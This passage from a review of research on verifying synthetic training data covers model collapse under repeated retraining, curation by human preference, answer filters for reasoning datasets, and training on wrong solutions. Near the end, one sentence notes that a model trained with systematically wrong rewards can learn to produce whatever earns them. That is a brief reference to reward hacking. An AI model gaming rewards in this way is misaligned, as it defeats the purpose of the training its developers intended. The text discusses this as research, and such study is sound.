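With random selection, the student did worse than the generator when both trained on the same number of summaries, and almost as well when it trained on more. The oracle gave the best results, and students trained on its top 12.5% of generated summaries beat a model trained on all the professional ones. However, the oracle and the final test both used Rouge-1, so the oracle selected summaries for the same quality that the test measured.

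Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator, Llama-2, but the summaries it selected were about as useful for training as random ones. When Llama-2 selected from its own summaries, the model trained on them outperformed Llama-2. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 picked examples that were easy to learn from, and that Llama-3's scores were less related to the quality of Llama-2's writing. The self-selected data also contained new information, because Llama-2 had trained on only an eighth of the articles. In the eigenvalue task, where the model had to choose among answers to one question, its own preferences did not help.

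However, Llama-3 only measured how predictable each summary was, which is a crude substitute for judging it. It might have done better if it had compared each summary with its article. The result is still a good reason to test a verifier on the generator's own output before paying for a more capable model.

### Repeated rounds lead to the verifier's own answer

Feng and colleagues retrained only once, whereas Yi and colleagues studied repeated rounds. Their theory again uses linear regression, and their verifier accepts an example if it fits some rule within a certain distance of a central one. After one round, the expected squared error has three parts:

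error = sampling noise + random error left over from the real data + (verifier's bias)²

Sampling noise shrinks as the number of accepted examples grows. The remaining error comes from the limited real data used to train the first model, and filtering reduces it by rejecting examples that fit the verifier's range poorly. Filtering also adds bias if the centre of that range differs from the truth. It helps if the random error it removes is greater than the bias it adds.

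With more rounds, the influence of the original data fades and the bias remains. Yi and colleagues proved that if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model converges to the centre of the verifier's range, which they call its "knowledge center".

Adult heights are again a simple example. The true average is 170 cm and the standard deviation is 10 cm, but a first model, based on a small sample, estimates the average as 166 cm. In each round, the current model generates a very large number of heights, a verifier keeps those between 157 and 187 cm, and the next model uses the average of the remaining heights as its own. The verifier is slightly biased because the middle of its range is 172 cm. It would reject about 10% of real people as too short and 4% as too tall.

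| Round | Estimated average | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 166.0 cm | 4.0 cm |
| 1 | 168.8 cm | 1.2 cm |
| 2 | 170.2 cm | 0.2 cm |
| 3 | 171.0 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 4 | 171.5 cm | 1.5 cm |
| In the long run | 172.0 cm | 2.0 cm |

The estimate improves quickly, passes the true value and then gets worse. A developer who stopped after two rounds would have an excellent model, but would need an independent measurement to know when to stop. With a narrower range around the same centre, the estimate would reach 172 in fewer rounds and end in the same place.

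Yi and colleagues define a model as collapsed if its long-run error is larger than the first model's. The model in the table improved, because it ends 2 cm from the truth instead of 4 cm. But if the first estimate had been 169 cm, the same verifier would have increased the error from 1 cm to 2 cm, which counts as collapse. So for repeated retraining, a verifier has to be closer to the truth than the first model.

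A check with only one limit works much worse. If the verifier rejected everyone over 187 cm but nobody for being short, each round would pull the estimated average down. Yi and colleagues proved that the estimate would eventually fall below any given level. A filter that removes long answers but never short ones is similar, although the proof is about a single average, not a language model.

### Handwritten digits and news summaries

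To test the theory on images, Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits. The verifier was another network that estimated how likely a picture was to be real. In each round, they kept the 10% of generated pictures that scored highest for each digit and retrained the generator on them. They selected within each digit because otherwise the easiest digits to draw would have dominated the dataset.

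They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower score is better. After 40 rounds with filtering, the best model scored 21.17, and its digits were much sharper than the first model's. Without filtering, the images degraded severely. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56.

The verifier used to reach the FID of 21.17 was trained on all 60,000 real images, so a developer who could build it could also have trained the better generator directly. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving earlier or even got worse. When the first generator was trained on all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved the FID.

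Yi and colleagues also measured how well the model accounted for real images it had not seen, using a loss where lower is better. As the theory predicts, this loss improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse. It ended at about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real images. In the later rounds, the FID was still improving as the pictures became cleaner, but the model was becoming less able to represent the full range of real handwriting. Yi and colleagues attribute the limit on quality partly to the verifier's tendency to reject digits that are hard to generate.

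Yi and colleagues also ran 15 rounds with SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on an eighth of a set of news articles with human summaries. In each round, the model summarised the training articles, and the researchers kept the 12.5% of summaries with the highest Rouge-1 scores. The scores of models trained on these summaries rose for several rounds and then levelled off. The gain was small, since the graph on the researchers' poster only covers scores from 0.145 to 0.165.

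Without filtering, the score stayed close to its starting value. Filtering therefore improved the summaries, but the test could not show that it prevents collapse, because there was no collapse even without it. The oracle was also unbiased by the test's standard, so the experiment could not check whether early gains reverse when a verifier is slightly biased.

### Stricter filtering is not always better

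Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, show that a stricter check can fail to produce a better model even when the verifier never makes a mistake. In their setup, again a linear regression, a generator that learned from limited data answers new questions with some added randomness, much as a language model does when developers raise its sampling temperature. An oracle accepts each answer whose error is below a chosen tolerance. The developer then retrains either all of the model's parameters or, as developers often do to save compute, only some of them.

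When only some parameters were retrained, lowering the oracle's tolerance first reduced the model's error and then increased it. A very strict oracle leaves few examples to train on. At small tolerances, the share of answers that pass is roughly proportional to the tolerance, so halving it roughly doubles the number of answers that must be generated for each accepted example. The fixed parameters also keep their old errors, which disturb the retrained parameters more when there are few accepted examples.

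A strict verifier can also reduce the variety of the training data. If the generator adds little randomness, an answer passes mainly when the model was already nearly right about that question. The accepted examples then repeat what the model can already do and leave out the questions it could learn most from. This does the most harm when all the parameters are retrained.

A moderate amount of randomness in the generator is useful. A generator that always gives nearly the same answer repeats its own error, and filtering can't correct it. With more randomness, some answers land closer to the truth and the oracle selects them, but with too much, hardly any answers pass.

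Sheen and Zhou checked these predictions on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. A linear model learned from 2,048 ratings and generated 32,000 scores for other pairs, and the verifier accepted the scores that were close enough to the human ratings. An intermediate tolerance gave the lowest error, whether the researchers retrained all of the model's parameters or half of them. But when they fixed the number of accepted examples at 3,048, a strict tolerance with moderate randomness worked best. This suggests that strictness did harm largely by leaving too little data, which a developer could fix by paying to generate more.

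### Filtering by preference narrows the output

Many generated images end up in training data because someone liked them. The image generator Midjourney gives users four images per request, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the ones users chose to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when models repeatedly train on images selected this way.

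Suppose half of a model's pictures show planes and half show birds, and people who see one of each choose the plane 60% of the time. The model generates pictures in pairs, somebody picks one from each pair, and the next model reproduces the mix of chosen pictures. This mild preference raises the share of planes to 55% after one round, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty, even if everyone still likes birds.

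Ferbach and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They give each output a reward, a number that determines how likely people are to choose it. The average reward rises in every round until all the remaining outputs have the highest reward that the first model could reach. The size of each rise depends on how much the rewards vary. The model keeps improving according to the preferences that guide the filter, but it also collapses if collapse is defined as a loss of variety.

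In an experiment with small photographs from ten classes, a filter that favoured planes led the model to produce almost only planes within ten rounds. A filter that kept the images a classifier identified most confidently, whatever their class, looked more neutral. But it also made the class proportions increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

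Adding real images prevented this. When the training set was two-thirds real images and one-third filtered generated images, the classes stayed about equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the model can move from the real data, but when each image is chosen from four, the limit applies only if the chosen images make up less than a quarter of the training set.

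Real data gives less protection against people who filter in bad faith. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data could not counteract choices designed to mislead the model. People's preferences may also shift as they get used to a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies this shift and lists it among the risks, along with loss of diversity.

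A check for correctness need not narrow the output in the same way. If every right answer has the same chance of passing and every wrong one fails, Ferbach and colleagues' theorem implies that the right answers keep their original proportions. Rare right answers could still disappear by chance, as they do without a filter. In practice, developers often rank the examples that pass and keep the best, which again favors some right answers over others.

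### What the oracles would cost

Filtering can improve a model only if it brings in information that the generator lacked. In most of these experiments, that information came from exact answers or a large amount of real data.

| Experiment | What the generator learned from | What the best verifier relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues (Feng and colleagues) | 200,000 solved examples | The exact answer for every matrix |
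| News summaries, one round (Feng and colleagues) | An eighth of 307,000 professional summaries | All 307,000 |
| Digits (Yi and colleagues) | 500 real images | 60,000 real images |
| News summaries, 15 rounds (Yi and colleagues) | An eighth of the human summaries | All of them |
| Sentence similarity (Sheen and Zhou) | 2,048 human ratings | 7,229 further human ratings |

Computing a Rouge-1 score takes almost no work once a human summary exists. But if a professional earned $50 an hour and took ten minutes per summary, writing 307,000 of them would cost about $2.6 million, or $8.33 each. Reusing the same references for 15 rounds would cut this to 56 cents per check, still far more than a small model's summary costs to generate. The summarisation tests show what a perfect check could achieve, but they do not show that such a check is cheap.

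A developer with that many human summaries could also train on them directly. Direct training gave the better model for digits, but for news summaries, the model trained on the oracle's selection did better, at least by Rouge-1. Filtering may therefore sometimes help even when references exist.

A small audit can show whether a cheaper, less reliable verifier is close to good enough. Feng and colleagues recommend estimating p* before training. On a task with two labels, the condition is that more than half of the kept examples are right, so the developer could have people check a sample of them. If 60 of 100 sampled labels were right, the true share could plausibly be from 50% to 70%, so the developer would need a larger sample or a better verifier.

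Neither Feng and colleagues nor Yi and colleagues repeatedly retrained a language model using a verifier that makes mistakes, as most developers would have to do. Their largest student had 7 billion parameters, and they tested language models only on news summaries, each with a human reference. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended writing may have no single correct model to converge to. Their verifiers applied the same standard throughout, and the generators were trained only on what passed. Retraining can raise the ψ of a fixed check, so a verifier that was good enough at the start might not stay that way.

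## When does unverified data train a model just as well?

In the experiments on collapse, a student counted as a failure if it ended up worse than the generator. Many developers only want a small model to learn from a much stronger one, and such a student can improve greatly while staying well behind its teacher. Several studies of this situation have found that checking the teacher's answers added little or nothing.

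### Answer filters in OpenThoughts

OpenThoughts is a project to build open datasets that teach models to reason. Its paper, *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments. These covered every step of building a dataset, from choosing questions to choosing a teacher model, so only some tested answer checks. To test each option, the team normally fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 31,600 examples prepared that way and averaged its scores on eight tests of maths, code and science.

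To compare answer filters, each was applied to 63,200 answers written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and a student model was trained on 31,600 of the remaining answers. The table gives the student's average score over all eight tests, in per cent.

| Filter | Maths data | Code data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with all 63,200 answers | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
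| Most common answer | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges correctness | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
| Small text classifier | 40.7 | 42.3 | 36.8 |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| Longest answers | 40.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 |
| Only answers in English | 41.1 | 40.6 | 37.4 |
| No long paragraphs | 38.0 | 30.3 | 35.9 |

No filter gave a significant gain over training on everything, and Guha and colleagues left filtering out of their final recipe. But the unfiltered set had twice as many examples, so the random half is the better baseline for judging what a filter selects. Against that baseline, no filter helped on maths, but most helped on code, where filtering with the classifier added 2.5 points and keeping the most common answer added 1.5. For a developer who had already generated all the answers, filtering the code data would have halved the training run without significantly improving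 the model.

The checks for correctness were also weak. GPT-4o-mini had to judge the work of a much stronger model without an answer key. In a separate experiment, it wrote one unit test for each Python program. A student model trained on 16,000 examples, with the failing programs removed, solved 36.0% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, while one trained on a random 16,000 solved 38.5%. Gureja and colleagues had found that correct code helped, but they used better tests.

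With more reliable checks, the effect of verification varied with model size. The project had verified an earlier dataset, OpenThoughts-114K, using answer matching and unit tests. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 64.5% after training on the verified data and 62.1% after training on an unverified version, while a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9% and 45.0% respectively. At each size, the difference went the same way in maths, code and science. Guha and colleagues say only that verification may hurt the smaller model and help the larger one. Perhaps a larger model learns the general style of reasoning quickly and then gains more from accurate data, but two model sizes are too few to establish that.

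Selecting the questions helped much more clearly. When GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty of code questions and the team kept the hardest, the student averaged 43.0%, compared with 39.7% for randomly chosen questions. For maths, the team kept the questions that a model had answered at greatest length, and the average rose from 35.2% to 41.9%. These checks select for usefulness instead of correctness, and they happen before the teacher writes anything.

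### Two attempts at the same code change

Shen and colleagues removed unit tests from the production of training data for coding agents. They replaced them with soft verification, which compares two attempts at one change:

1. The teacher receives a randomly chosen function and a vague instruction that it has a certain type of bug, from a list of 51. It explores the repository and edits the code, which produces an original patch (a set of changed lines).
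2. The teacher writes a description of the change, in the form that a programmer would use to propose it to colleagues.
3. The teacher starts again with only the description and tries to make the same change.
4. A program calculates the share of lines in the original patch that reappear in the repeat:

r = lines in both patches / lines in the original patch

If six of ten lines reappear in the repeat, r is 0.6, and extra lines do not lower it. Shen and colleagues call a trajectory hard-verified when r is 1, although nobody has run a test. Agreement shows only that the teacher could reproduce the change from its description, and the change may not have been a good one.

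Comparing the lines takes almost no compute, but the repeat attempt has to be generated, with all the rereading that makes agent data compute-intensive. The developer uses the repeat as a training example, so that compute isn't wasted. If the original attempt also goes into the dataset, the check adds almost no compute beyond what it took to generate the two examples.

To test how strict the check had to be, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on sets of up to 7,400 trajectories, using thresholds for r from 0, which accepts everything, to 1. They tested the trained models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people have confirmed to be solvable. At each training set size, scores differed by at most 2.9 points across thresholds, and models trained on the original, unchecked attempts did about as well. The final model, SERA-32B, was trained on unfiltered repeats from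 a stronger teacher and solved 49.5% of the problems.

This is good evidence against a large benefit from strict agreement, but the experiment could have missed a small one. The differences were close to statistically significant (p = 0.066) with only three runs per condition, and the researchers estimate that reliably detecting a one-point difference takes about 15 runs. The experiment also never compared patches that pass tests with patches that fail them. Across 1,036 evaluations of various models, average line overlap closely tracked the share of problems solved, but that does not show how well overlap identifies a single bad patch.

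### What the savings include

Shen and colleagues report that their method is 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith and 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning at equal performance, but little of either saving comes from skipping the tests.

The new method needs about $60 of trajectories to train a model that solves 32.6% of the problems, compared with an estimated $3,395 for SWE-smith. It uses roughly 320 trajectories instead of 6,500, a factor of about 20. Each one also costs 19 cents instead of 52, a factor of 2.8, mainly because the researchers ran an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on rented chips instead of paying for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the SWE-smith result also used an older base model, Qwen 2.5. When both methods used Qwen 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4,776 examples, the new method reached 30.0% and SWE-smith 25.3%, a real but much smaller advantage. The SWE-smith estimate leaves out test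 runs and the building of environments, so the 57-fold saving doesn't include the saving from avoiding them, which may be larger in practice.

Reaching a score of 39.4% cost $9,202 for SkyRL-Agent, which used reinforcement learning to learn from its own attempts, and $352 for a model that imitated a teacher. The teacher already scored 50.5%, and a developer without a better model to imitate cannot make that saving.

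Some filtering did help to specialise a model in one repository. The researchers trained on 8,000 trajectories from each of three projects and tried removing patches longer than 40 lines, then also trajectories whose tool outputs averaged more than 600 tokens.

| Project | No filter | Short patches only | Short patches and short outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 49.9% | 52.2% | 50.1% |
| Sympy | 46.7% | 51.1% | 44.9% |
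| Sphinx | 32.3% | 30.3% | 37.1% |

These filters take almost no compute and do not check whether the data is correct. But no single setting worked for all three projects, and the Sphinx result comes from only 44 test problems. On general data from many repositories, neither filter made a difference.

### Solutions with the wrong final answer

Unfiltered data usually contains many right answers, so good results from training on it do not show that the wrong ones are useful. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained student models on wrong answers alone. They had Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, write up to 64 solutions to each problem, then built one dataset from solutions with right final answers and another from solutions with wrong ones. Human-written solutions, where they existed, formed a third dataset. The table shows each student's best accuracy during training,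 in per cent.

| Task | Student | Human solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | Gemma, 2 billion | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | Llama, 8 billion | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Competition maths | Gemma, 2 billion | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Competition maths | Gemma, 9 billion | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Short Python programs | Gemma, 2 billion | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Short Python programs | Llama, 8 billion | 40 | 43 | 49 |
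| Short Python programs | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma, 2 billion | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama, 8 billion | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen, 1.5 billion | – | 18 | 34 |

Surprisingly, training on a model's wrong solutions worked better than training on people's correct ones. The last two columns matter more to a developer deciding whether to filter, because they compare right and wrong solutions from the same generator. Training on wrong solutions worked slightly better on school maths, where each set had only 594 examples, and worse everywhere else. In Countdown, a puzzle where the player must reach an exact target by calculating with a few given numbers, training on right solutions worked about twice as well. The student models still learned something from the wrong ones, since none could solve the puzzles without examples or training.

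A larger test found an even smaller difference. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 right solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. Student models trained only on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the maths accuracy of those trained on the right ones, and their improvement over the untrained models was 94.7% as large. On science, general knowledge and code, the two groups were within about a point of each other on average. The set of wrong solutions was 16% larger, which may have slightly helped the models trained on it.

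Adding wrong solutions to right ones can also help. With only 512 right solutions, adding five times as many wrong ones raised a small student model's accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of right solutions grew. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding wrong solutions with its own training method, GLOW, gave a gain of 5.51% over right solutions alone on types of task outside the training data. In *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), students trained on unfiltered data also did better than those trained only on solutions with right answers.

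### Why wrong examples can teach

One explanation is that the teacher is much stronger than the student, so even its failures are worth copying. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the teacher got 46% of its attempts right, while one of the students solved only about 13% of the same problems before training. But test scores do not predict how well a model teaches. Guha and colleagues got better results with QwQ-32B as the teacher than with DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 scored 23 points higher on one science test.

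A wrong solution can also contain mostly sound reasoning. A student can learn from it how to break a problem into parts and check intermediate results, even if an arithmetic slip makes the final answer wrong. Yu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight. The models improved about as much as with a random set of problems, so they were probably learning how to work through problems more than learning new answers. Students trained on wrong solutions also got better at the problems those solutions had answered incorrectly. The 4-billion-parameter student improved by 21.5 points on them, compared with 23.3 after training on right solutions. Shen and colleagues also found that the reasoning matters. When they deleted it from their agent trajectories and kept only the actions, the student's score fell from 41% to 23%.

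If a model learns from the sound steps in a solution, training on solutions with no sound steps should not help. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write solutions full of invented formulas and false theorems, then mixed them with solutions that had right answers. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma student scored 12% before training on any of these solutions. It scored 23% after training only on solutions with right answers, 18% when a quarter of the data was flawed, 14% when half was, and 8% when all of it was. Training on ordinary wrong solutions gave 19%, about the same as the mixture with a quarter flawed.

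The same experiment only partly supports a third explanation, that students learn best from text resembling their own. This helps explain why model-written solutions beat human ones. When Gemma-2-27B reworded the human solutions without changing their content, the 2-billion-parameter student's accuracy on competition maths rose from 17% to 20%, and the 9-billion-parameter student's from 30% to 37%. But the fully flawed solutions were as easy for the student to predict as the right ones, and training on them still made the student worse, so familiar style does not make up for flawed content. Style also cannot explain why right and wrong solutions by one teacher are often about equally useful, since both are in that teacher's style.

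Finally, wrong examples may look useful partly because filtering them out also removes good material. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares 1,000 solutions with the 421 among them that had right answers, and finds that the filter mainly removed long, exploratory attempts at hard problems. The standard deviation of solution length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. A student model trained on the full set wrote more on harder problems, while one trained on the filtered set largely did not. The filtered set was also less than half the size, so the comparison mixes the effect of losing those attempts with the effect of having less data. The OpenThoughts experiments separate the two better. On code, some filters selected better examples than random sampling did, but the gain only made up for losing half the data. On maths, filtering did not help even when the sets were the same size, so having less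 data cannot be the whole explanation there.

### Contrary results from 2026

Checking data has helped more when training agents to do machine-learning research. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) compares training on all of an agent's trajectories with training only on those that beat a baseline program. Training only on the successful ones gave the best results, and lowering the standard to admit more data did not help. Failed research attempts may be less useful for training than failed maths solutions because so many of their steps are unproductive, but the study did not test that.

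There is little evidence for larger students. The 32-billion-parameter OpenThoughts model did better with verified data. The most relevant other test is in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), which uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with about 35 billion parameters, as an agent that trains other models. Filtering the agent's training data by how the agent behaved gave an overall score of 30.66, and filtering by the outcome gave 26.13. Outcome filtering improved results in eight of the twelve settings and behavior filtering in seven, but the outcome-filtered agent completed a successful training run in only ten settings, while the behavior-filtered agent did so in all twelve. Because both sets were filtered, the experiment shows which kind of check was more useful but not how an agent trained on unfiltered data would have done.

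Shen and colleagues suspect that verified code will matter more once a student has learned the basic skills of navigating a repository and turning a request into an edit. Their results give some support to the idea that quality matters later. In small and medium amounts, data from a weaker teacher worked as well as data from a stronger one, but its benefit levelled off in larger amounts.

### Where unverified data should fail

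If these explanations are right, unfiltered data should be much less useful when a model trains on its own solutions. The model already has the habits those solutions demonstrate, so it gains little from imitating them, and its errors can build up over repeated rounds, as in model collapse. Data from a teacher only slightly better than the student should have nearly the same problem. Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue experiment fits this prediction, since even a very large number of unfiltered answers from a similar model produced a worse student.

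Reinforcement learning also differs from fine-tuning because a reward for the final result determines which attempts the model learns to repeat, whereas fine-tuning trains it to imitate a whole solution, including its sound steps. If the rewards are systematically wrong, the model can learn to produce whatever earns them. Chandra and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, though they cite work in which models improved under reinforcement learning despite incorrect rewards. Such cases suggest that training can sometimes bring out abilities a model already has, but they are a poor reason to skip a reliable check.

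Wrong examples should do the most direct harm when a model is learning facts. A maths solution with a wrong total can still teach the method, but a sentence that gives the wrong cure for a disease contains no method to learn. Davidson and colleagues used invented facts to show that a model can learn such a sentence whether or not it is true. Yu and colleagues did not test whether wrong examples can teach new facts, so their results do not justify leaving medical or historical data unchecked.
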